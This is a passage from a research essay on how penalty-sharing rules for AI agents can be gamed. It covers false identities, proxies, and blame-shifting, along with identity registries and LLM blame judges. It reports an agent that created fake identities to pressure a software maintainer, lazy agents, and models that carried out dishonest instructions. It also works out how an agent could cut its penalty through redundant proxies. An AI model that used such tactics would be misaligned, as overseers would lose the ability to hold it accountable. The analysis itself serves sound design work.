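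Mazorra also examined a mechanism that resembles the difference score. It charges each participant only the part of the cost that the others' stated values don't cover. Two people who each value the platform at 1/3 can't fund it. But if one of them adds two false identities that each claim to value it at 1, either claim alone covers the cost, so nobody pays. The two pumps avoid their difference scores in the same way.

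Removing the incentive to invent names can raise the worst-case social cost, which Mazorra defined as the cost of the platform plus the value lost by everyone left out. Suppose a mechanism makes false names unprofitable, covers its costs and meets a few standard conditions, such as giving people no reason to misstate their values. With n people, its worst-case social cost is then at least (n + 1)/2 times the lowest possible. The Shapley mechanism's worst case is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the lowest possible, and Mazorra proved that this holds even when people use false names in their own interest. With 100 people, the factor is at least 50.5 for the first mechanism and about 5.2 for the Shapley mechanism.

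This suggests judging a rule by what happens when parties manipulate it, not only by whether they can. But the reassuring result depends on features that a side-effect penalty lacks. A person who invents names for a platform pays for each one and can refuse if the price is too high, while the supervisor can't decline her share of a spill. Manipulation can also do more harm here. An agent that earns 25 units for running its pump leaves it off when the penalty is 30. If a second, interchangeable pump under another name reduces the penalty to 20, the agent runs both and 60 units spill.

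## Can identities be tied to whoever controls them?

Holding a controller responsible for everything its identities did works only if the designer knows which identities it controls. Two pumps registered under different names might belong to one AI agent or to two unrelated firms, and the record of the spill would look the same in either case. The designer can look for signs that the same agent controls both pumps, or require every agent to carry an identifier that names someone behind it.

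### Grouping before dividing

Burnat and Davidson search for such signs in training data that people sell under several accounts. Their method groups the data before it divides the payment:

1. Compare the submitted items, such as images or documents, in pairs, and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to treat each pair as one item. The evidence can be similar content, matching digital fingerprints, licences or timestamps.
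2. Link the pairs that pass. Items connected by links, directly or through other items, form a cluster.
3. Choose a representative for each cluster. For example, one copy can stand for ten, so that the extra copies don't affect the result.
4. Treat each cluster as one party, and calculate its share with the Shapley value or another rule that averages what parties add.
5. Divide each cluster's share among the identities that supplied its items.

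They call this a quotient semivalue. For a spill, the items would be the open valve and the running pumps. Linking the agent's two pumps leaves two parties, the supervisor and the pump cluster. Each bears 30 units, whether the spill needed one pump or both.

Choosing a representative needs more care when the rule divides a harm. One pump can stand for two if either alone was enough to cause the spill. But if the spill needed both, a designer who kept only one would calculate that nothing spilled, so the representative has to include everything the cluster did.

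Burnat and Davidson proved that, under two conditions, splitting an identity doesn't change its controller's total. The clusters and their representatives must stay the same after the split, and the controller's identities must together receive the same part of each cluster's share as a single identity would. The theorem is an equality, so it applies to penalties as well as payments.

### One false link and one missed link

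Suppose either of the agent's two pumps was enough to cause the spill, and a worker nearby was running a compressor that had nothing to do with it. The designer divides each cluster's share equally among its items:

| Links | Supervisor | Agent | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: the two pumps form one cluster | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| False: the compressor joins the pumps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed: each pump stands alone | 40 | 20 | 0 |

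The agent saves 10 units either way. The false link moves them to the worker, and the missed link moves them to the supervisor.

A better division inside the cluster would protect the worker. The Owen value, for example, would assign the compressor nothing because the compressor adds nothing to any group. But a better division wouldn't protect an unrelated firm whose pump could also have caused the spill. If the agent and the firm run one pump each, the firm's correct share is 10 units. Wrongly grouping the two raises the firm's share to 15 and lowers the supervisor's from 40 to 30.

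The effect of a missed link also depends on how the pumps combine to cause the spill. If the spill needed both pumps, missing the link would raise the agent's total from 30 to 40 units, so the agent would be better off if the designer found the link.

The difference score for a whole controller resisted splitting and merging best, but it is also the most sensitive to these errors. If either pump alone was enough to cause the side effect, one missed link cuts the agent's charge from 60 units to zero. If the designer charged every member of a cluster for the cluster's whole effect, the worker could be charged 60 units for running a compressor because of one false link.

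Burnat and Davidson also proved a limit on how far a controller's total can move when the evidence is imperfect. The change, up or down, is at most

A + L + D + 2Kη.

A measures how much of a cluster's share the controller gains or loses by using more names. L is the value of items that fall outside their proper cluster and now count as new parties. D is the change in value of the clusters the designer still matched correctly. The last term covers estimation errors, where K is the number of clusters and η is the largest error in any cluster's value.

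With the missed link in the table, A is zero. The second pump escapes with a value of 10, so L = 10. The first pump's cluster falls from 30 to 10, so D = 20. The limit is therefore 30 units, while the agent's total falls by 10.

The limit covers decreases as well as increases, so it remains useful for a penalty. But it doesn't cover a controller that makes several of its own clusters look like one. An agent would gain from doing that when it takes both pumps to cause the spill.

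### What the benchmark found

Burnat and Davidson tested the method in a simulated market where eight providers supplied 60 examples each to train a classifier. One provider tried to increase its payment by using extra accounts. The manipulation gain is its total payment divided by what it would have received honestly, so 1 means that the attack made no difference. The averages are over 50 runs:

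| Attack | Shapley value by account | Grouped by similarity | Grouped by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-duplicates under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clean split into three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

In a clean split, each of the provider's examples appears under only one account, so comparing examples across accounts reveals nothing about the owner. An AI agent could create the same problem by giving each proxy a different part of a job. The designer would then need evidence about the owner, such as account or licence records.

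A data seller benefits from a ratio of 1.74, but the same ratio applied to a penalty would make it 74% larger, so an agent benefits from ratios below 1. Without any grouping, the raw Banzhaf value gave the provider with duplicates a ratio of 0.70, and grouping by true owner raised it only to 0.87. Applied to a penalty, these ratios would reduce it by 30% and 13%.

The similarity threshold, where 1 means identical, also needs tuning for each kind of data. On photographs, the method worked at thresholds of 0.90 and above. On news articles, it worked at 0.90 and below, but at 0.95 it missed the near-duplicates and the gain was 1.78.

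In another test, Burnat and Davidson started with accounts grouped by their true owners and added random errors. Removing 40% of the correct links raised the gain on near-duplicates from 0.96 to 1.13. Adding false links between 40% of the unrelated pairs raised it to 2.46, worse than the 1.71 with no grouping. Each cluster's payment was split equally among its accounts, so an attacker with several accounts in a mixed cluster collected several shares.

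An agent facing a penalty would avoid those extra portions by using fewer names. Dividing by the number of items instead reversed the effect for clean splits, where false links reduced the attacker's gain to 0.84. That protects a data buyer, but if a penalty were divided this way, the agent's share would fall by 16% and others would have to make up the difference.

### Guarantees for groups and for copies

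Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, studied markets that treat each supplier's whole dataset as one party. A supplier can then divide its data among subsidiaries, which they call a shell company attack. They proved that the attack pays on average when the expected value U(s) of s randomly drawn data points satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0.

A small case shows where this expression comes from. Suppose three equal loads stand on a floor, and one operator owns two of them. Let h(s) be the harm that s loads cause, with h(0) = 0. Registered as one, the operator's loads have a Shapley value of [h(2) + h(3) − h(1)]/2. Registered separately, they have a total of 2h(3)/3. Splitting therefore changes the operator's share by

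[h(3) − 3h(2) + 3h(1)]/6.

If it takes one load or all three to collapse the floor, splitting raises the operator's share of a 60-unit harm from 30 to 40. If it takes two, splitting lowers the share from 60 to 40. An operator facing a penalty would split in the two-load case, while a data seller would split in the other two.

Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for every individual data point and add up the values for each group. With this method, the operator's share is 40 units in all three cases, however it registers its loads. They proved that this is the only method that satisfies group versions of Shapley's axioms and a further requirement, faithfulness, under which a group's value can't depend on how everyone else's data is grouped.

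Faithfulness is also an equality, so the protection applies to harms too. But the method in effect assigns shares by input instead of by name, so an agent can still change its share by running another pump. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two methods by using clusters to remove duplicates and then adding up the values of each supplier's clusters.

Han and colleagues call a rule replication robust if a party that copies its resource under new names never receives more in total. This is the usual guarantee in research on copying, but it doesn't stop an agent from using copies to reduce its penalty, because the definition allows the total to fall.

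Han and colleagues study games in which a party adds less to larger groups, and a second copy of a party adds nothing to a group that already has one. A rule is replication robust if a party can't gain by copying itself. This holds in all such games exactly when copying never increases the total weight the rule places on groups up to any given size. The Shapley value fails because copying shifts its weight towards small groups, where a party adds the most. Han and colleagues designed a "Robust Shapley value" that reduces the weight on small groups.

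Take again the room that either a worker's tap or any one of the agent's pumps can flood, causing 60 units of harm. Under the three rules, the agent pays:

| Pumps the agent runs | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value | Robust Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The rule that Han and colleagues built to resist copying rewards copying most here. In their games, as the agent adds copies, its total under the Shapley value rises towards the harm it would have caused alone (60 units here), while its totals under the raw Banzhaf value and the difference score fall towards zero. A designer penalizing harms should therefore prefer the Shapley value, even though it fails their test. This doesn't apply to the original spill, where extra pumps lower the agent's Shapley share.

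### Recording who is behind an agent

Content can't link identities that have nothing in common, so somebody has to keep a record of who controls them. Burnat and Davidson cite Douceur's 2002 argument that a distributed system can't stop people from creating many identities unless it has a trusted authority or makes identities depend on something scarce.

Several recent proposals would create such records for AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a digital authorisation that lets a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and what that user has permitted. Agents often impersonate their users instead, so the website can't tell that an agent is involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing impersonation with "on-behalf-of" access tokens that name both the user and the agent.

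Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed these tokens and other technologies. Each leaves something open that matters for attribution:

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificate, under the SPIFFE standard | Which running program is connecting | Which model and instructions drive the program |
| On-behalf-of token | Which user authorised which agent | Who started a long chain of agents |
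| Agent Card, in Google's A2A protocol | The agent's stated name, address and skills | Whether the statements are true, since the operator writes them |
| Credential tied to a fingerprint of the model | That the model is the one the issuer approved | Whether someone has manipulated its reasoning |

The gap in the second row matters when proxies start other proxies. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace it back to the person who started it.

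The payments company Block uses SPIFFE certificates in production with OAuth, a common standard for granting software limited access. But according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Agents that share a key appear as one identity, so these organisations merge their agents' identities without anyone trying to manipulate a rule.

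*Provable Authority* (2026) describes payment protocols from Google and Visa. Google's records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to a particular transaction, and Visa's lets merchants authenticate agents. Such records help settle whether a user approved a purchase, but they don't establish whether one controller is behind two agents with different users.

Governments are also working on ways to identify agents. In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST published ten principles in a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every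 principle. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the US intelligence official Doug Cossa had said in August that the government still lacked a unified system for identifying agents across its agencies. Singapore's cybersecurity agency already tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

### Identifiers, owners and controllers

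*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) recommends cryptographic identifiers that are unique worldwide without a central provider. Unique identifiers don't prevent splitting, because a controller can still create many agents, each with its own identifier.

More detailed identifiers can even make the division of blame worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart. That is sensible for tracing a failure, but if a designer divided blame by identifier, an agent running nine interchangeable pumps through nine copies would be assigned 6 units of blame instead of 30. The framework also recommends linking identifiers to the people or organisations behind them, and a designer would need to use those links before dividing blame.

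Registries are meant to link an agent's identity to whoever controls it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an identifier establishes only that an agent was involved, and proposes a register that also names a legal person who answers for the agent. EU law has a registration requirement, but only for providers of a narrow class of high-risk AI systems. *AICID* (2026) offers an early prototype of a registry for AI systems that write scientific papers. The operator must log in with ORCID, the identifier that human researchers use.

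The party named in a registry may still not be the controller a penalty should apply to. Suppose one firm owns both pumps, but two separately trained agents decide when to run them. Grouping the pumps by owner would make each agent's penalty depend on a pump it can't switch off. Conversely, two firms might use copies of one agent that pursue the same goal, and a registry of owners would list them separately.

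Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's actions to a human who may have to answer for them. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change. They expect people to resist even thin identification, because anyone who might be liable for an agent would prefer its actions to be hard to trace.

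Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AIs run. Every official action needs the company's digital certificate, and the AI in charge can give other AIs limited permission to use it. When the company does harm, it pays with money and computing power that its AIs need for their own goals. They argue that those AIs would therefore share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and that companies that chose badly would run out of resources. If so, each surviving company would behave roughly like one agent.

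This is a prediction about incentives that no experiment has tested yet. It also depends on each company having enough to lose. One controller with several poorly funded A-corps would recreate the problem Shavell described, in which a party that can't pay for a harm has little reason to prevent it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to judge whether identity frameworks for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

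### The cost to privacy

Burnat and Davidson note that better records of where data came from leave its providers with less privacy. Tying AI agents to the people who use them also reduces those people's privacy. A woman might have one agent book medical appointments and another apply for jobs. If both carry an identifier that leads to her name, a clinic and an employer could connect the two agents.

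An agent can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing what the credential contains. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such proofs can also stop different services from recognising that they are dealing with the same agent. But that protection removes the links a designer needs to group a controller's identities.

As a compromise, the credential issuer could keep the links secret and reveal them only after a harm. The clinic and the employer would then learn nothing about the links in ordinary use, but everyone would have to trust the issuer with a record of who runs which agents.

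## Is there evidence that AI systems or people exploit attribution?

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that a rule can assign an agent a smaller share of the same harm, which the arithmetic for the plant's pumps, proxies and approvers establishes. The second is that somebody rewards an agent for having the smaller share, which depends on how developers train it. The third is that an agent has changed its behavior for that reason, which only observation can establish.

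A direct test would train the same agent twice, changing only how the penalty divides harm. If the agent ran a redundant second pump under one division rule but not the other, and the same amount spilled both times, the rule would be the likely reason. No published experiment appears to have done this, or to have found agents that learned to split, merge or induce others' actions under a divided harm penalty. The closest work with language models divides the credit for success.

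### Agents trained on a share of the credit

Language models often work in teams, with a planner that assigns subtasks and workers that search the web or run tools. If developers give every member the same reward for a right answer, no member's reward reflects what it contributed. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a training method that adds an individual reward. One language model plays every role, using a different prompt for each. Its reward in each role combines a shared score of 1 or 0 for the team's final answer, a score for valid tool use, and a marginal credit for that role's contribution.

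A worker's marginal credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker's contribution masked. SHARP takes its name from the Shapley value, but this is a difference score applied to success. The planner gets λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The table applies these formulas to some simple cases with no other workers:

| What the workers did | Each worker's credit | Planner's credit |
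|---|---|---|
| One worker found the answer | 1 | λ |
| Two workers found it, and either was enough | 0 | 0 |
| Two workers each found a necessary half | 1 | λ |
| One worker's mistake spoiled the answer | −1 | 0 |
| Two workers made mistakes, and either was enough to spoil it | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show the two-pump problem in a reward that developers have used for training. The team fails in both, but a worker loses no credit for its mistake if a colleague's mistake would have spoiled the answer anyway. The planner's credit is zero whether its workers were harmful or merely useless. Every role still loses the shared reward when the answer is wrong, so the incentive is weaker than under a penalty based on shares alone. The second claim is true of a real training method in this limited form.

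There is no sign that agents trained with SHARP have acted on the incentive, but nobody has looked for one. On four question-answering benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best method without individual credit. On one of them, MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 47.00 to 47.60 when only the planner received individual credit, to 48.00 when only the workers did, and to 50.76 when both did. Answers were scored against an answer key, so the agents weren't just inflating their own credit.

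Another result, a fall in the proportion of harmful calls to workers from 5.48% to 4.40%, is harder to interpret. A call counted as harmful if the worker's credit was negative. Two workers who make equally damaging mistakes both have a credit of zero, so the proportion can fall because workers make fewer mistakes or because their mistakes overlap more. None of the study's four research questions addresses which happened.

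Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a training signal but leave the experiments for later. They use the Shapley value only when a team succeeds, because a failed team scores zero and its members' credits would have to add up to zero. They argue that this would blur responsibility and could penalise attempts at repair. For failures, they look for the first message that takes the team off track and train the agent that wrote it to prefer a better one.

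This replaces a divided penalty with a single culprit, so the order of events matters a great deal. Suppose a judge considers the plant on track as long as nothing has spilled. If the supervisor opens the valve and the agent then starts the pump, the agent made the decisive mistake. If the pump was already running when the supervisor opened the valve, the supervisor made it. The same two contributions cause the same spill in either order, but whoever contributed first escapes the blame.

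Yang and colleagues also state that an agent gains almost nothing by duplicating another agent's work. That's true if the agent only repeats what it has read, because it has nothing to repeat once the other agent is removed from the calculation. But if it does the same work independently, either agent alone is enough for success, so the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a divided penalty. Copies of one language model each submit a set of claims, the group delivers the combined set, and the Shapley value divides the group's score among the copies. In one version of the score, a true claim adds 1/t and a false claim subtracts c/t, where t is the number of true findings available and c sets the size of the penalty for an error. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its probability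 of being true is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1.

If two copies make the same false claim, they split the loss, because either one is enough to put the claim in the combined set. With ten findings available and c = 1, a copy that makes a false claim alone loses 0.1, but if another copy repeats it, each loses 0.05. The group's loss is 0.1 either way. An agent could therefore halve its penalty for a false claim by getting another copy to repeat it. It would also give up half the credit if the claim turned out to be true, so on average it gains only when the repeated claim falls below the threshold.

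Moving a loss between copies gains little when they share one network trained on all their credit, as with proxies that are copies of the agent. SHARP's roles also share a network, but their difference scores don't add up to a fixed total, so overlapping mistakes can still reduce the network's total penalty.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calls it a classical observation that dividing a system's reward among agents can misalign their private incentives. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) says that credit must also reach an orchestrator's decisions about whether to create other agents, and describes this as one of the least studied levels of credit assignment. A penalty meant to deter an agent from using proxies would have to apply to those decisions.

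Training has already produced a related failure. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on their teammates, as a persistent problem in multi-agent training. A lazy agent benefits from a reward that doesn't track its own contribution, so it is plausible that agents would also learn to exploit a gap between the share of a harm assigned to them and the harm itself. However, lazy agents only do less work and don't shift blame to anyone.

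### What agents have done about blame

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, during the institute's tests in July 2026, an agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure a software maintainer to approve its code. This shows that an agent can present itself as several people without being told to, but this one was trying to complete its task, and no rule divided blame between the identities.

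Language models also show a mild version of a familiar human bias when they judge their own part in an outcome. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), 400 pairs of agents played a foraging game. Each agent chose one of nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering more food but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the gain or loss equally. Each agent then rated its own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

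On average, the agents claimed 0.031 more credit for a harvest than blame for a capture. In a sample of 764 people who had played the same game, the gap was 0.081. Both people and agents took more responsibility when they had chosen the riskier location. This effect was stronger after a capture than after a harvest for people, but the reverse was true for agents. An agent that had chosen the riskier location therefore took on less extra blame for a capture than a person would have.

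The game did not reward the agents for these statements, since the pair split its payoffs equally whatever either agent claimed. The statements therefore show a bias in how the agents describe events rather than an exploit. Okada and colleagues tested only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using prompts to give it different attitudes to risk. They also found that agents' statements about responsibility did not predict how far they compromised with their partners, and they warned against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

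Other agents make the opposite mistake and accept blame they don't deserve. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely told coding agents that their correct work had caused later failures. Across 14 recent models, the agents then damaged correct work in up to 60.06% of runs. Stronger models often did so even after recovering the evidence that cleared them. A person or another agent could easily shift blame onto an agent that accepts it this readily. Adding a control to the software around the model reduced the harm by 74%.

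### How reliable are automated judges?

The Shapley value and the difference score both require working out what would have happened without a given party. In practice there may be only a log, which a language model reads to identify who was at fault. An agent's penalty then depends on what the model concludes from the log.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for such judges. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may speak many times in a log, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

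Du and Chen, whose auditing system Audita separates involvement in a harm from culpability, reran the benchmark's three judging methods with a newer open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B. They also entered a reduced version of Audita that only reads the log, because nobody can rerun the events behind these logs:

| Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best original results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
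| Reads the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Reads one step at a time | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Repeatedly halves the log | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Audita without reruns | 40.8% | 32.1% |

The judges have become much better at finding the step but no better at naming the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a slightly higher step accuracy, 36.2%, for a 2025 causal inference method. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that first filtering for abnormal parts of a run improves six existing judges by 11.2% at naming the agent and 7.7% at naming the step. The setups differ, so these figures don't establish a single best score.

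This accuracy is too low to base a penalty on. Suppose a judge that is right 53.5% of the time assigns all 60 units of a spill to either the agent or the supervisor. The agent's expected penalty is 32.1 units if it was responsible and 27.9 if it wasn't, a difference of only 4.2 units. Anything that made the judge slightly more likely to blame the supervisor could reduce the agent's penalty more than good conduct would.

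Language-model judges also struggle to find no one at fault. Du and Chen gave them 300 simulated accidents that had no culprit, and the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The judges named someone in every run with all three judging methods. In another test, a worker was struck during maintenance because someone with a duty to halt the machines did not. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the one who had failed to act as a candidate. A judge that rarely notices who failed to act gives an agent little reason to issue a warning.

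In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) found what seems to be the opposite. In his simulated supply chain, six agents working for different companies handled an order in turn, and each filed a report. In some episodes he planted a defect at one of the first five steps. A separate language model read the reports and judged where any defect had entered. In 7,996 episodes with no defect and no alarm, this auditor accused nobody. The results probably differ because Du and Chen's judges knew an accident had happened, while Arslan's auditor saw only reports that everything was fine.

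The auditor became much less careful once an agent raised a false alarm, naming an innocent party in 34.4% of defect-free episodes with one model running the supply chain and in 62.6% with the other. In 95% of episodes with a defect, it chose an origin that an agent had suggested. With one of the two models, it found the true origin in only 4.1% of cases where no agent had suggested it. A random guess among the five steps would have been right 20% of the time, and the same auditor was right 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents instead.

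Arslan then deleted one clause from the reports, in which the agent said where it suspected the defect had come from. Accuracy rose to 45.2% in the cases where no agent had suggested the true origin, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where an agent had. Removing the clause helps only if the agents' suspicions are wrong often enough. Two more capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without wrong suggestions, by 8.5 to 39 percentage points.

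These results show that an accusation in a report can move blame to an innocent party, but they don't show an agent making one for that purpose. Arslan's agents received no reward for escaping blame, and misreading the evidence is enough to explain their wrong suggestions. If a designer trained agents on the auditor's verdicts, an agent could use any report it wrote to influence its own penalty.

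### What people do when they can delegate

There is experimental evidence for the third claim in people. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one participant choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or pass the choice to a second participant who would also profit from the unfair one. Those who lost out could pay to punish the others. When the second participant chose the unfair division, most of the punishment fell on that person rather than on the one who had delegated. The prospect of punishment also gave participants a strong motive to delegate. They were responding to how other people assigned blame, much as parent companies may have responded to a court ruling that protected them from their subsidiaries' debts.

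The same thing can happen without any punishment. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had participants repeatedly decide how much money to share with a recipient, or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often almost nothing. Participants who hired agents never had to choose the selfish division themselves and could keep whichever agent served them best. This is evidence that people delegate to avoid feeling responsible, but the experiment had no rule for dividing blame that they could exploit.

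Köbis and colleagues extended this research to machines in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants could earn more if an AI system misreported the results of die rolls for them. They sought more cheating when they could set a broad goal or choose training examples than when they had to specify what the system should report. Language models were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The roles would be reversed in the plant, where the agent would be using the person to distance itself, rather than the person using the machine.

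How people divide blame between humans and machines might make that reversal easier. Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. If only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. A system that learned from such judgments would do better when the person sharing control had also made a mistake. However, the study measured only how observers assign blame, and no machine in it stood to gain from their judgments.
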